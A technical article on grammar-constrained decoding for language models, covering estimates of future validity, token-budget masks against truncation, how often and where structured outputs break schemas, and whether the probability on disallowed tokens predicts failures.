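The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without a grammar. With the mask, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because every string that began with 0 had to finish as 00000.

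### Estimating future validity

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that probably have no fast solution. The proof uses a model that picks every symbol uniformly at random. For that model, multiplying Φ by the number of possible endings gives the number of valid ones (1/16 × 16 = 1 after a first 0 in the example), so a fast way to compute Φ would also count a grammar's strings quickly. In real language models, each probability also depends on the entire preceding text, so a program can't compute Φ for separate parts of the grammar and combine the results. If the specification permits only a short list of outputs, however, a program can compute Φ by running the model on all of them and adding up the probabilities.

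The cheapest estimate in the paper looks one token ahead. For each allowed token v, it adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be allowed after v:

Φ̂(xv) = Σ p(u), summed over every u allowed after xv

The estimate uses the probabilities p(u) from the current step, because computing the actual probabilities after each candidate v would require a separate model run. It therefore needs only lookups in the checker, which add less than half a millisecond per position on typical JSON schemas.

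With the real probabilities, Φ̂(xv) is simply 1 − m at the next step, and its error is

Φ̂(xv) − Φ(xv) = Σ p(u) (1 − Φ(xvu)), summed over every u allowed after xv

The error is never negative, so this version never overestimates the risk and usually underestimates it. It is accurate when almost every allowed token leads to a valid ending, and inaccurate for nested brackets near a length limit. Suppose six brackets are open, the grammar permits exactly six more characters, and the model gives an opening and a closing bracket a probability of 0.5 each. After one closing bracket, the next character must also be a closing bracket, so the estimate is 0.5. But the model still has to write five closing brackets in a row, so the true value is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

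To test the estimates, the paper used each of them to correct a masked decoder and compared the resulting outputs with the model's own distribution over valid strings. The measure was total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A toy language model wrote bracket strings up to three levels deep and 16 characters long, of which 988 are valid:

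| Estimate of Φ | Distance | Largest error in Φ | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (ordinary mask) | 0.418 | 0.986 | 0 |
| One step, current probabilities | 0.359 | 0.861 | 0 |
| One step, real probabilities | 0.290 | 0.825 | 1.4 |
| Eight simulated endings per candidate | 0.018 | 0.565 | 86.4 |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0 | 0 (computed in advance) |

The 0.014 in the last row is sampling noise. Looking one step ahead reduced the distance by 14% with almost no extra computation, but its probabilities were off by as much as 0.861, so it is a poor forecast for an individual output. It did worse on four small sets of permitted JSON outputs, lowering the distance from 0.247 to 0.008 on one but raising it on the other three, because a single choice in these sets changes everything that can follow.

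The bias also occurs in a full-size model. Given three permitted status objects, Qwen3-8B's own probability of choosing "error" was about 8%, but it chose "error" 27% of the time under a mask. Computing Φ exactly removed the difference. The paper's most extreme result, a distance above 0.99 for Qwen3-8B on brackets, is less informative about practical formats, because in one run of that test the model had about a one in 70 million chance of writing a valid string, and nearly all of that chance was for the empty string.

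Park and colleagues estimate Φ from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask, records how much probability the mask removed along each sample, and lowers its estimate of Φ for that sample's prefixes. In the 17-string example, one run that produces 00000 is enough to correct the estimate for a first 0. Real grammars have far more dead ends, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. Melcer and colleagues find that it performs much like rejection sampling when many different errors are possible.

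Özgü and colleagues train a predictor in advance, and their method comes closest of these to forecasting violations. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unmasked outputs from Mistral-7B-Instruct and labelled every token by whether the finished output parsed. A logistic regression learned to predict the label from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token itself, without token probabilities. They then used its predictions to correct a masked decoder. On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the average KL divergence from the model's own distribution over valid outputs fell from 0.165 to 0.038. It was 0.129 with the token as the only input, so most of the improvement came from the parser and lexer states. The full regression did better than the ordinary mask on three of four SQL queries and worse on the other. These tests compare distributions of masked outputs, so it is still unknown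 how well the regression would rank individual unmasked outputs by risk.

### Tokens needed and tokens left

Truncation can be predicted without token probabilities. The distance to acceptance, d, is the fewest tokens that would turn the prefix into a complete valid output, and r is the number of tokens left before the length limit. For `{"age": 3`, d is 1, because a closing brace finishes the object. If d is greater than r, the limit will cut the output off before it is complete, whatever the model writes.

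*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) computes d, the length of a shortest path to a complete output, in advance for every state of the checker. The difference r − d, the slack, is the number of tokens an output can still waste. A token on a shortest path lowers both r and d by one, so the slack stays the same. An optional space lowers only r, so it uses one token of slack. An opening bracket typically uses two, because it also adds a closing bracket to the tokens still needed. If an output has a slack of 200 and the model writes only optional spaces, the 201st space makes the output impossible to finish.

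The same comparison works before generation starts. Asadulaev ran Qwen3.5-2B on six JSON schemas with output limits ranging from two tokens to the length of the model's full answer. For a schema describing an event, the full answer was 75 tokens long and the shortest valid output was 18. Across the six schemas, 72 runs had a limit below the schema's shortest valid output, and all 72 failed, as predicted.

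The other 90 limits left enough room for a valid output, but an ordinary mask produced one only three times. The test was deliberately harsh, since nearly every limit was shorter than the answer the model would have given.

A budget mask prevents these failures by permitting a token v only if

1 + d(xv) ≤ r

If d ≤ r at the start, the budget mask always allows at least one token, the next one on a shortest path. After any allowed token, at most r − 1 tokens are still needed and r − 1 are left, so d ≤ r still holds. When r reaches zero, d must also be zero and the output is complete. No weaker rule guarantees this, because every token the mask removes would make truncation certain.

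With the budget mask, all 90 outputs were valid. For schemas that refer to themselves, such as one for a tree whose nodes contain further nodes, Asadulaev used a more cautious version that counts bytes instead of tokens. It produced valid outputs at 54 of 61 limits, and the seven failures were all at the tightest limits. The ordinary mask produced valid outputs at two of the 61. On the six ordinary schemas, the budget mask changed nothing until the last 17 to 38 tokens.

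The extra computation is small. Dang and colleagues found that decoding took 1.10 times as long with their budget mask as with no mask, and 1.08 times as long with an ordinary mask. On function calls in JSON, the output satisfied the specification about 95% of the time with the ordinary mask and every time with the budget mask.

But a budget mask can turn a truncated output into a valid one with a wrong answer. At a limit of 32 tokens, Asadulaev's event had the date "2026-11-" and an empty string for the city. In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) set the limit 10% above the length of the reference answer on 100 JSON tasks. Their budget mask covers JSON syntax but not the schema. With greedy decoding, every output was valid JSON, but only 62% of those from Gemma 2 2B followed the schema and 21% matched the reference. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 51% and 2%. Searching over many continuations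 raised the matches to 58% for Gemma and 41% for Llama, but made generation 11 to 20 times slower. An application that uses a budget mask should record when the mask removes a token that the grammar allows, because the answer may have lost content at that point.

### Outputs that never close

JSON permits any amount of whitespace between its parts, strings of any length and unlimited nesting, so a model can keep adding to an output without writing a disallowed token. If all the likely alternatives are also allowed, m stays near zero, and if the model strongly predicts the repeated tokens, entropy is low and top-token probability is high. None of the three signals then gives a warning, and the output fails only because it reaches the length limit.

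In Kato and Tarashima's tests, the three ordinary masking tools produced valid JSON on only 1% to 36% of tasks, mainly because the models spent tokens on whitespace that makes JSON easier to read. Prompting the models for compact JSON had mixed results. For Gemma 2, it raised one tool's rate from 5% to 8% and lowered another's from 36% to 17%.

Asadulaev found cases that would probably have failed under a much larger limit too. When asked for an arithmetic expression as a tree, Qwen3.5-2B kept nesting under every decoder he tried. Decoding stopped only at the 400-token limit or, in his own system, at a nesting depth of 64. In another task, the model repeated replies in a discussion thread until it ran out of tokens. Loops also occur without a required format. With greedy decoding and step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-4B reached a limit of about 16,000 tokens on 16 of 20 programming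 problems, and in 11 of those 16 it was repeating one sentence. With the recommended sampling settings, 15 of the 20 answers were still truncated.

Kato and Tarashima also measured the perplexity of truncated outputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p per token, so a lower value means that the model assigns the tokens higher probability on average. Under an ordinary mask, truncated outputs had lower perplexity than the reference answers but higher perplexity than outputs that matched the reference. Average token probability might therefore separate truncated outputs from successful ones to some extent, but a threshold loose enough to accept the reference answers would also accept many truncated outputs.

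Slack is a better warning because every wasted token reduces it, even when the model gives that token a high probability. A server can also detect repetition directly. Asadulaev's server cancels a reply once its last n tokens have occurred three times in a row, for several values of n between 8 and 128. If the whitespace is optional, a stricter grammar can forbid it.

### Rules without a useful token check

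All of these methods need a checker that detects when a prefix has become impossible to finish validly. The usual checkers don't detect this for conditions that involve several fields. Suppose an invoice must list non-negative amounts that add up to a stated total, and the model has written `{"total": 10, "lines": [7, 5`. The lines already add up to 12, so no valid ending exists, but a checker that enforces only the JSON Schema still allows numbers, commas and a closing bracket. The value of m computed with this checker can stay near zero until the validator rejects the finished invoice. In such cases, m is the hazard of breaking the part of the specification that the checker enforces, not the full specification.

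If the total comes after the lines, the model can still produce a valid output until it writes the total. If the total comes first, a purpose-built checker has to keep a running sum and reject any line that exceeds what remains of the total.

A requirement that a program pass its tests is harder still, and even a perfect checker would give little early warning, because almost any unfinished Python program can still be made to pass, for example by redefining a faulty function further down. Nearly every token is therefore allowed, and the disallowed end-of-stream token becomes likely only when the model is about to stop. Checkers do exist for narrower rules about code, such as type rules, but Kato and Tarashima note that these methods test sampled candidates one at a time instead of computing the full mask. This is slow and gives at best a rough estimate of m.

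Future validity is still well defined for all of these rules, because it depends only on whether the finished output passes. Özgü and colleagues' training method could use any validator's results as labels. But a parser's state does not include values such as an invoice's running total, so a useful predictor would need them as additional inputs.

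## Which rules failed outputs break, where and how often

Whether token probabilities can give a useful warning depends on which rules models break and how often. A stray bracket fails validation because of a single disallowed token, while an over-long summary fails only because the model kept writing past the limit. A score that works when a third of outputs fail may be useless when one in a thousand does.

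### Nine models on the same task

In August 2026 Verma ran a three-step question-answering pipeline on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The first step lists the entities in a question and gives each an identifier, the second collects facts about them, and the third writes the answer. The prompt contained the schema for each step, but no mask enforced it. When an output failed, the pipeline sent the validator's error back to the model and asked again, up to three more times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed (28%):

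| Failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that breaks its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unparsable output | 1 | 0.1% |

Stray commas and unclosed brackets hardly appear. The one output that failed to parse was empty, after the model had used all 4,096 available tokens. None of the 2,875 attempts that reached the checks comparing two fields, such as whether a stated count matches a list, broke those rules. Outputs that failed earlier checks were not tested against them. Ordinary masks can't enforce these rules, so the lack of violations slightly weakens the case for forecasting when they will be broken.

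Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the failures. All 475 of its first attempts had a code fence, although the prompt forbade fences. Without this model, the overall failure rate is 9.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most reliable of the nine models, failed on 3.5% of attempts.

Models with similar failure rates broke different rules. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed on 14% to 16% of attempts, but the most common failure was a bad identifier for GPT-4o mini, excessive length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a copy of the schema for GPT-4o. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) found a similar difference in function calls, recording many missing parameters for both GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 but a wrong call format almost only for GPT-5. A threshold fitted to one model's failures may therefore work poorly on another's.

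The fences also hid other violations. When Verma removed them, 327 of the 681 outputs passed, but the other 354 failed, nearly always because a text was too long. A pipeline that strips fences before validating would count 20% of the attempts as failures instead of 28%, and a risk score for that pipeline would mostly have to predict whether a text is too long.

### The schema's share of the failure rate

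Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 28 of 178 attempts, and 18 of those failures were texts over their character limit. Most were slightly over. For a notes field with a limit of 250 characters, for example, the failed texts had 251 to 315. Verma also validated the same 178 outputs against a schema with limits of 800 to 1,200 characters. All 18 length failures passed and no valid output became invalid, so changing the schema alone lowered the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6%.

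Failure rates also differ between steps of the same pipeline. On first attempts, the three GPT-5.6 models together failed 29 times out of 251 when they had to invent identifiers, never when they collected facts, and five times when they wrote the answer. The fact step enforces the same identifier pattern, but the model only has to copy identifiers that already passed.

An early-2025 benchmark shows the effect on a larger scale. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected about 10,000 real schemas and asked Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for one greedy output per schema. The share of schemas with a valid output fell steeply as the number of fields rose:

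| Schemas | No mask | Mask (Guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% |

The mask doesn't reach 100%, partly because Guidance, the masking tool, accepted only 60% of the largest schemas. Other tools accepted more schemas but enforced them less strictly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of 45 categories of rules, and Guidance did in one. Invalid-token mass computed with XGrammar could therefore miss violations in many of these categories.

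Changing only how a schema presents a task can cause failures. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) merged several functions into one, and the system then rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, usually because the model called one of the original functions by name. A clearer schema can prevent failures. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested a function parameter whose description gave only some of the accepted values, and all 88 calls failed without an error message. When the schema included the full list, none of 89 calls failed this way.

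### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Failure rates reported in 2025 are mostly high. Lu, Li and colleagues introduced SchemaBench, whose schemas average about 35,000 characters, in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025). GPT-4o failed 16% of the tests on complex schemas, 38% of those with extra format rules written in plain language, and 63% of those that required it to insert a string full of special characters. On a subset of the benchmark, 8% of GPT-4o's outputs did not parse as JSON, compared with 23% for Llama 3.2 3B and 36% for MiniCPM-3 4B.

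In practice people mostly use easier schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) analysed about nine million uses of a web-scraping library from mid-2025, and 93% of the outputs were valid. In a sample of 93,695 outputs that limits repeated schemas, most of them written by GPT-4o mini, 96.5% were valid. Validity fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65% once it had 200 or more keys. Few schemas are that deep, though, and one template accounts for at least half of the sample, so these thresholds may not apply to other data. Some failures began before generation, when the scraper fetched an error page or a CAPTCHA instead of the content. Checking the input could catch those without token probabilities.

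Newer models fail less often. In the 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the median model followed the schema on 97.5% of 5,000 text records without a mask, and GPT-5.4 followed it on 99.97%. Six of the 21 models never produced unparsable JSON, but GPT-OSS-20B produced it on 13.2% of records. Failure rates were higher on longer and messier inputs. GPT-5.4 failed on 8% of records from scanned documents and 13% of those from meeting transcripts, where the limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut off some answers.

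Vendors' schema enforcement doesn't eliminate failures either. Brach and colleagues measured failure rates of 1.2% for GPT-5.6 and 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with enforcement on. On the meeting transcripts, enforcement reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate from 14% to 4%, but GPT-5.4's rose from 13% to 19%. In the three models that Singh and colleagues tested, enforcement changed the share of correct values by at most 3.3 percentage points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) likewise found that enforcing a schema on small models turned many invalid outputs into valid ones with wrong answers.

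Low failure rates make it hard for a score to be useful, because a larger share of the outputs it flags are valid. Suppose a score flags 90% of violations and 10% of valid outputs. About 95% of flagged outputs would be violations at Haiku 4.5's failure rate of 66%, 25% at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.5%, and one in 370 at GPT-5.4's 0.03%. Low failure rates also affect calibration and make scores hard to evaluate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 255 attempts contain only nine failures, too few to estimate AUROC reliably.

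### What each failure looks like in the token probabilities

The position of the first disallowed token limits how early invalid-token mass, m, can give a direct warning. The table shows what is possible in principle with a checker that enforces the full schema.

| Failure | First disallowed token | Invalid-token mass | Entropy and top-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence or prose before the JSON | The first token | Rises before the model has written anything | No warning if the model is confident |
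| Value outside a fixed list | The token where the value stops matching the list | Rises at that token | Warning only if the model is uncertain |
| Identifier that starts with a digit | The digit | Rises at the digit | Warning only if the model is uncertain |
| Unescaped quotation mark inside a text | Usually the next token | Usually rises one token late | Possible warning at the mark |
| Missing required field | The closing brace | Rises at the brace | No warning if the model is confident |
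| Text over its character limit | The token that crosses the limit | Rises only close to the limit | None specific to the limit |
| Output over the token limit | None | None | None specific to the limit |

A code fence is the easiest failure to detect because a program only has to check the first token. Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero and opened every first attempt with a fence, so the fence must have been its most probable first token each time. The entropy at that position may well have been low.

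A value outside a fixed list is also visible at one token. Verma's schema allows an entity to be a person, place, organization, concept or "other". If the model is about to write "event", the first letter rules out every permitted value, so m at that position includes the probability of "event" and of any other unlisted label. Entropy would rise just as much if the probability were split between two valid labels. Such failures are rare. They make up eight of the 1,126 failures in the table above, and *SilentProbe* found a value outside the declared list in only three of 395 calls.

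When a model returns a copy of the schema, the timing of the warning depends on whether the validator allows unknown fields. GPT-4o returned such a copy in 29 of 70 first attempts at the answer step, producing keys such as `properties`. The validator ignored unknown fields, so the output could still have passed if the required fields had followed. It could no longer pass only once the model closed the outer object without them. If the schema had forbidden unknown fields, m could have risen at the first wrong key.

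Length is the hardest of the common failures to predict. A checker that counts characters allows any word until the text reaches its limit, then only the closing quotation mark, so m jumps to nearly 1 if the model is in the middle of a sentence. This jump comes very late. Sonnet 4.6's over-long notes exceeded their limit by 9% on average, so about nine-tenths of the text came before the first disallowed token. If the checker doesn't count characters, m stays at zero throughout. Entropy and top-token probability reflect the choice of the next word, which can look the same in a text of 240 characters and one of 260. A program that compares the character count with the limit would give a better warning than any of the three signals.

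Compliance with rules that require counting may also drop the most when there are many rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that followed one to twelve rules. As rules were added, compliance with structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell about twice as fast relative to its starting level as compliance with rules about individual words.

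### A parser whose failures come late

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) records where in the output the first disallowed token appears. The model translates an English sentence into a Discourse Representation Structure, a formal description of the sentence's meaning. The output lists concepts and connects them by relative position. In "Tom shook everybody's hands", the concept for "shake" is marked `Patient +1`, meaning that its patient is the next concept in the list, which the model hasn't written yet. In a valid output, every such reference must point to a concept in the list, and the connections must form a single graph without cycles.

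Zhang wrote a checker that tests these rules token by token, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on 600, 1,256 or 9,057 sentences with correct outputs. On 1,132 test sentences, without a mask, the results were:

| Training sentences | 600 | 1,256 | 9,057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs, greedy | 23.9% | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| Invalid outputs, temperature 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Median position of the first failure | 71% | 80% | 89% |
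| Sentences with eight invalid samples out of eight | 10.2% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The positions are percentages of the output's length. With the most training data, stopping a failed output at its first disallowed token would typically save only 11% of its tokens. Saving more would require a signal that rises before that token.

Some failures come late because of the rules themselves. A reference to a later concept can't fail until the model tries to end the output, because the missing concept could still appear. The checker also tests for missing sections only at the end. Unresolved references and missing sections together made up 21% of first failures on the development set with 600 training sentences and 37% with 9,057. For these failures, m is high only when the model is likely to stop too early.

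More training data also changed which rules the model broke. Spelling and syntax errors accounted for 116 of 267 first failures with the smallest training set, but only nine of 35 with the largest. The other 26 involved references, cycles and similar rules that a context-free grammar can't express. Computing m from such a grammar would therefore give no direct warning of about three-quarters of the best parser's failures.

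### Failures that recur on the same inputs

With 600 training sentences, 55% of samples at temperature 1 are invalid. All eight samples fail on 10.2% of sentences, 13 times the rate of about 0.8% expected if samples failed independently. This means that some sentences are much harder for the model than others.

Zhang describes this with a beta-binomial model. Each sentence has its own failure probability π, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate is α/(α + β). Samples for one sentence are independent once π is fixed, so the chance that k of them all fail is the average of π^k over sentences:

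P(all k fail) = E[π^k] = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next sample fails, given that all earlier ones did. The correlation between the failures of two samples for the same sentence is

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The correlation between failures on the same sentence would be 0 if all sentences were equally hard, and 1 if each sentence either always failed or never did. Zhang measured 0.27. Together with the average failure rate of 0.55, this gives a beta distribution of failure rates across sentences with α ≈ 1.49 and β ≈ 1.22. The first sample then fails with probability 0.55, the second with probability 0.67 if the first has failed, and the eighth with probability 0.87 if the first seven have. The probability that all eight fail is therefore 11%, close to the observed 10.2%.

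In a stricter test, Zhang fitted the model to the first four samples of each development sentence and predicted how often all eight would fail. The predictions were 9.2%, 2.9% and 0.41% for the three training sizes, and the observed rates were 8.8%, 2.6% and 0.62%. Under this model, each further retry helps less. With the smallest training set, all sixteen of sixteen samples would fail on about 5% of sentences, compared with 0.007% if failures were independent. Zhang did not test the model beyond eight samples.

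The source of the risk affects both how to respond to a likely failure and how to judge a score. A retry is a weak response if the risk lies in the input. With 600 training sentences, sampling eight outputs and keeping the most probable valid one scored 69.6 out of 100 for agreement with the correct graphs, while a single masked output scored 75.2. With all the training data, the two methods scored almost the same, 91.8 and 91.9. Verma found that retries can fail even when the model receives error messages. In 24 pipeline steps, Haiku 4.5 used all four attempts and made the same field too long every time.

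A score can also achieve a good AUROC by recognising hard inputs, even if it can't tell which of two outputs for the same input will fail. Sentence length alone partly predicts which inputs are hard. With 600 training sentences, all eight samples failed on 18.9% of the longest quarter of inputs and on 6.2% of the shortest quarter. An evaluation should therefore compare token probabilities with simple properties of the input as predictors of failure, and test them on several outputs for the same input.

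Failures of different rules within one output are much less correlated. Vasileva found an average correlation of only 0.067 between pairs of rules, so each additional rule adds a nearly independent chance of failure. With eight rules, models followed each one 41% of the time on average but all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model followed each rule 41% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be followed less than 0.1% of the time. The observed figure is probably higher because it pools strong and weak models, just as pooling easy and hard sentences raises the eight-sample failure rate in Zhang's study.

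### Invalid-token mass during training

Zhang also tracked the probability of disallowed tokens during training. At each position in a correct output, Zhang ran the checker on the model's 32 most probable next tokens and added up the probabilities of those it rejected. This sum is a lower bound on m. With 600 training sentences, its average fell from about 14% to below 2% in the first sixth of training and ended between 0.05% and 0.09%. The ordinary training objective doesn't refer to the rules, but raising the probability of the correct token lowers that of all others, including the disallowed ones.

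Adding −ln(1 − m) to the training loss sped this up. After a tenth of training, the parsers with this penalty scored 3.6 to 11 points higher on the development set. By the end of training, they averaged only 0.74 points higher on the 600-sentence test set, and individual runs ranged from 4.15 points lower to 5.01 higher. A third method removed the disallowed tokens from the softmax during training, so the model never learned to avoid them. Its average mass stayed at 3% to 4%, and the parser scored 76.8 on the development set with a mask and 3.2 without one.

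The final averages look far too low to explain how often the parser failed. At 0.07% per token, a typical 45-token output for this task would contain a disallowed token about 3% of the time, but 55% of the samples were invalid. One likely reason is that Zhang measured invalid-token mass after correct text, whereas a sampled output soon contains mistakes, and a wrong concept or reference can make later violations more likely. The sum also leaves out tokens below the top 32, and the samples came from the checkpoint with the lowest development loss, which may not be the final one. Low invalid-token mass on reference answers is therefore weak evidence that a model's own outputs will be valid.

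## Experiments that measure the probability on disallowed tokens

As Zhang's parser shows, a value of m means little unless the reader knows which text the program measured it on. The reader also needs to know which checker the program used and how much of the distribution the program could access.

### What interfaces return

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) report in *Certain but not Probable?* that in November 2025 the interfaces of OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These log-probabilities therefore give only a lower bound on m.

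The short list also makes the computed entropy too low. Toney-Wails and Wails assign the missing probability to a single "other" token, although it is spread over thousands. The shortfall, by Shannon's rule for splitting a choice in two, is the missing probability times the entropy among the missing tokens. Suppose the model gives a required colon a probability of 0.98 and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over 1,000 tokens. The true entropy is 0.24 nats, but counting those 1,000 tokens as one gives about 0.10. An error of 0.14 nats hardly matters in free text, but here it is more than half of the true entropy, and entropy is most useful for predicting violations at positions like this one, where only one token is allowed.

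The same study illustrates that when many answers are allowed, entropy can be high even if the output is valid. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to make ten kinds of random choice, such as rolling a die or picking a date. They worded each request in two ways and ran each wording five times. Every answer was valid, but GPT-4.1's average entropy was almost zero for a coin flip and about 2.6 nats for one of the date prompts. Because no answers were invalid, the experiment can't show what entropy looks like before a failure.

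If a server reports probabilities after applying the mask, m can't be calculated from them. For example, the server would report a probability of 1 for a colon that the grammar requires, even if the model had given it 0.02.

The remedy is to replay the finished output without the mask. This gives the probabilities at every position in a single pass, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. *Native Association* (Dmitriev and Liba, 2026) applies this to a small model that lists the players in a sports photograph in a fixed grammar. The replay takes about 150 milliseconds, or 10% of the generation time. Dmitriev and Liba average the token probabilities within each field, and keeping only the more confident half of the jersey numbers raises precision from 0.71 to 0.96. All the outputs are valid, so this confidence score predicts wrong values, not violations. They don't calculate m,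 though the same replay would have allowed it. *Native Association* also reports that, as of September 2026, closed vision-language interfaces returned no confidence for individual fields by default.

A server that stores both probabilities of the chosen token can calculate m without a list of allowed tokens. The mask divides the probability of every allowed token by the feasible mass, so

m = 1 − p(v)/q(v)

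where p is the unmasked probability of the chosen token v and q is the masked one. For " 3" in the age example, this gives 1 − 0.50/0.714 = 0.30. The calculation needs one probability of each kind per position, so the limit of 20 tokens doesn't matter. It is exact only if both probabilities use the same temperature and the decoder discards no tokens for other reasons, such as top-p. The replay must also use the original tokens, since the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways.

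A replay measures m along the masked output, which the unmasked model might never have written. These values can go into the formula that uses masked runs to estimate the rate of valid outputs. Calculating the hazard of an unmasked output requires the values of m along that output.

### A preregistered study of tool choice

Lee tested whether m predicts what a mask will do to an answer. Each prompt lists ten tools and tells the model to name the right one, or to write "None" if no tool fits. The 200 pairs of prompts share a user question. In one prompt of each pair the right tool is on the list, and in the other it is missing, so the right answer is "None". Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered the questions in English and Korean at temperature 0 under three conditions:

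- free generation of up to 256 tokens;
- free generation that stops at the first line break;
- a single line with a mask that permits only the ten names and "None".

With five server seeds, this came to 36,000 requests. Lee fixed the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data.

The experiment includes the second condition because a mask also determines where an output ends. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the line break lowered accuracy on the "None" prompts by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and masked generation would have shown a drop of 0.5 points and hidden both effects. Across the six combinations of model and language, switching from free to masked generation changed accuracy on these prompts by between −29.5 and +1.5 points. On prompts that needed a tool, accuracy rose in all six, by 10 to 63 points.

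Lee measured m at the first token of the second condition by adding up the probabilities of the recorded tokens that begin neither a listed name nor "None". The recorded tokens were the most likely ones and covered 98.2% of the distribution on average, so including the missing tokens would raise m by at most 0.018 on average. The calculation counts each name as allowed with or without a leading space, which can make m too low if the grammar allows only one of the two forms.

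The outcome was whether the mask broke a right answer, meaning that the model correctly answered "None" without the mask but not with it. This is an error and not a violation, because every masked answer is one of the eleven permitted strings. For questions that a model had answered correctly in both languages without the mask, Lee fitted a logistic regression:

P(mask breaks the answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁m))

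| Model | Answers broken | β₁ (95% interval) | Change in odds when m rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 295 of 750 | −2.37 (−5.55 to 0.37) | × 0.79 |
| 1.7B | 455 of 1,100 | 2.37 (1.27 to 3.58) | × 1.27 |
| 4B | 91 of 960 | 8.39 (4.48 to 14.41) | × 2.31 |

Mass was a clear predictor for the largest model and a weaker one for the middle model. For the smallest, the estimate had the opposite sign and its interval included zero. The estimates differed even though the models belong to the same family and received the same prompts, so a threshold for m fitted to one model may not work for another.

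In an exploratory analysis, Lee also found a breakpoint at m = 0.480, with an interval from 0.320 to 0.520. Below it, m did not predict the mask's effect on accuracy for individual questions, and above it m predicted the effect strongly. It would be a mistake to treat 0.48 as a safe limit. The effect on accuracy includes answers that the mask repaired, which offset those it broke, and the share of broken answers starts to rise at much lower values. For the 1.7B model in English:

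| m at the first token | Right answers broken |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | 14% |
| 0.07 to 0.13 | 30% |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | 62% |
| 0.33 to 0.40 | 100% |

The last row has only 30 runs, probably from about six questions with five seeds each. But the 4B model shows a similar rise in English, from at most 11% for m below 0.15 to 38% for m between 0.20 and 0.26.

The first row shows a limit of measuring only the first token. When m is below 0.03, the model's preferred first token is almost certainly one the calculation counts as allowed, so the mask should rarely change it. The 15 broken answers in that row probably went wrong at later tokens, or because the grammar rejected a spelling that the calculation accepted.

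For the 0.6B and 4B models, a higher m also made the mask more likely to correct an answer that was wrong without it. For the 1.7B model, the interval included zero. A link between m and repairs makes sense because a mask has more to change when m is high, and the change can make an answer right or wrong. Of the 698 outputs that the mask repaired, 545 had contained no readable answer without it. None of the 698 was a right decision that had lost the point only because of the scoring rule on the order of "None" and tool names. Depending on the model and language, m explained between 0.6% and 16% of the variation in the mask's effect on individual questions.

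Both of Lee's hypotheses about language failed. Average m was higher in Korean for all three models (0.63 against 0.39 for the 1.7B model, for example), so the mask should have broken more Korean answers. But the share of questions where the mask broke only the Korean answer was 22.7 points lower than the share where it broke only the English answer for the 0.6B model, and 11.5 points lower for the 4B model. For the 1.7B model it was 2.7 points higher, but the interval included zero. Lee also hypothesized that m would account for any difference between the languages, but at the same m, the odds that the mask would break an answer were between 59% and 88% lower in Korean. The same m can therefore correspond to different risks for different inputs, even with the same model and list of permitted answers.

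### How a chat template changes the mass

In the main study, the models continued a plain text that ended where the name of the tool should go. Most applications use a chat template instead, which adds markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. When Lee repeated the unmasked test with a template, the models often repeated the cue and wrote "tool: None" instead of "None". The first token was then disallowed, and median m rose for every model and language:

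| Model and language | Median m, plain text | No readable answer, plain text | Median m, chat | No readable answer, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 0.714 | 48.5% | 0.950 | 1.8% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 0.801 | 65.2% | 0.852 | 1.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 0.333 | 15.0% | 1.000 | 0.2% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 0.661 | 31.2% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| 4B, English | 0.268 | 9.2% | 0.991 | 0.5% |
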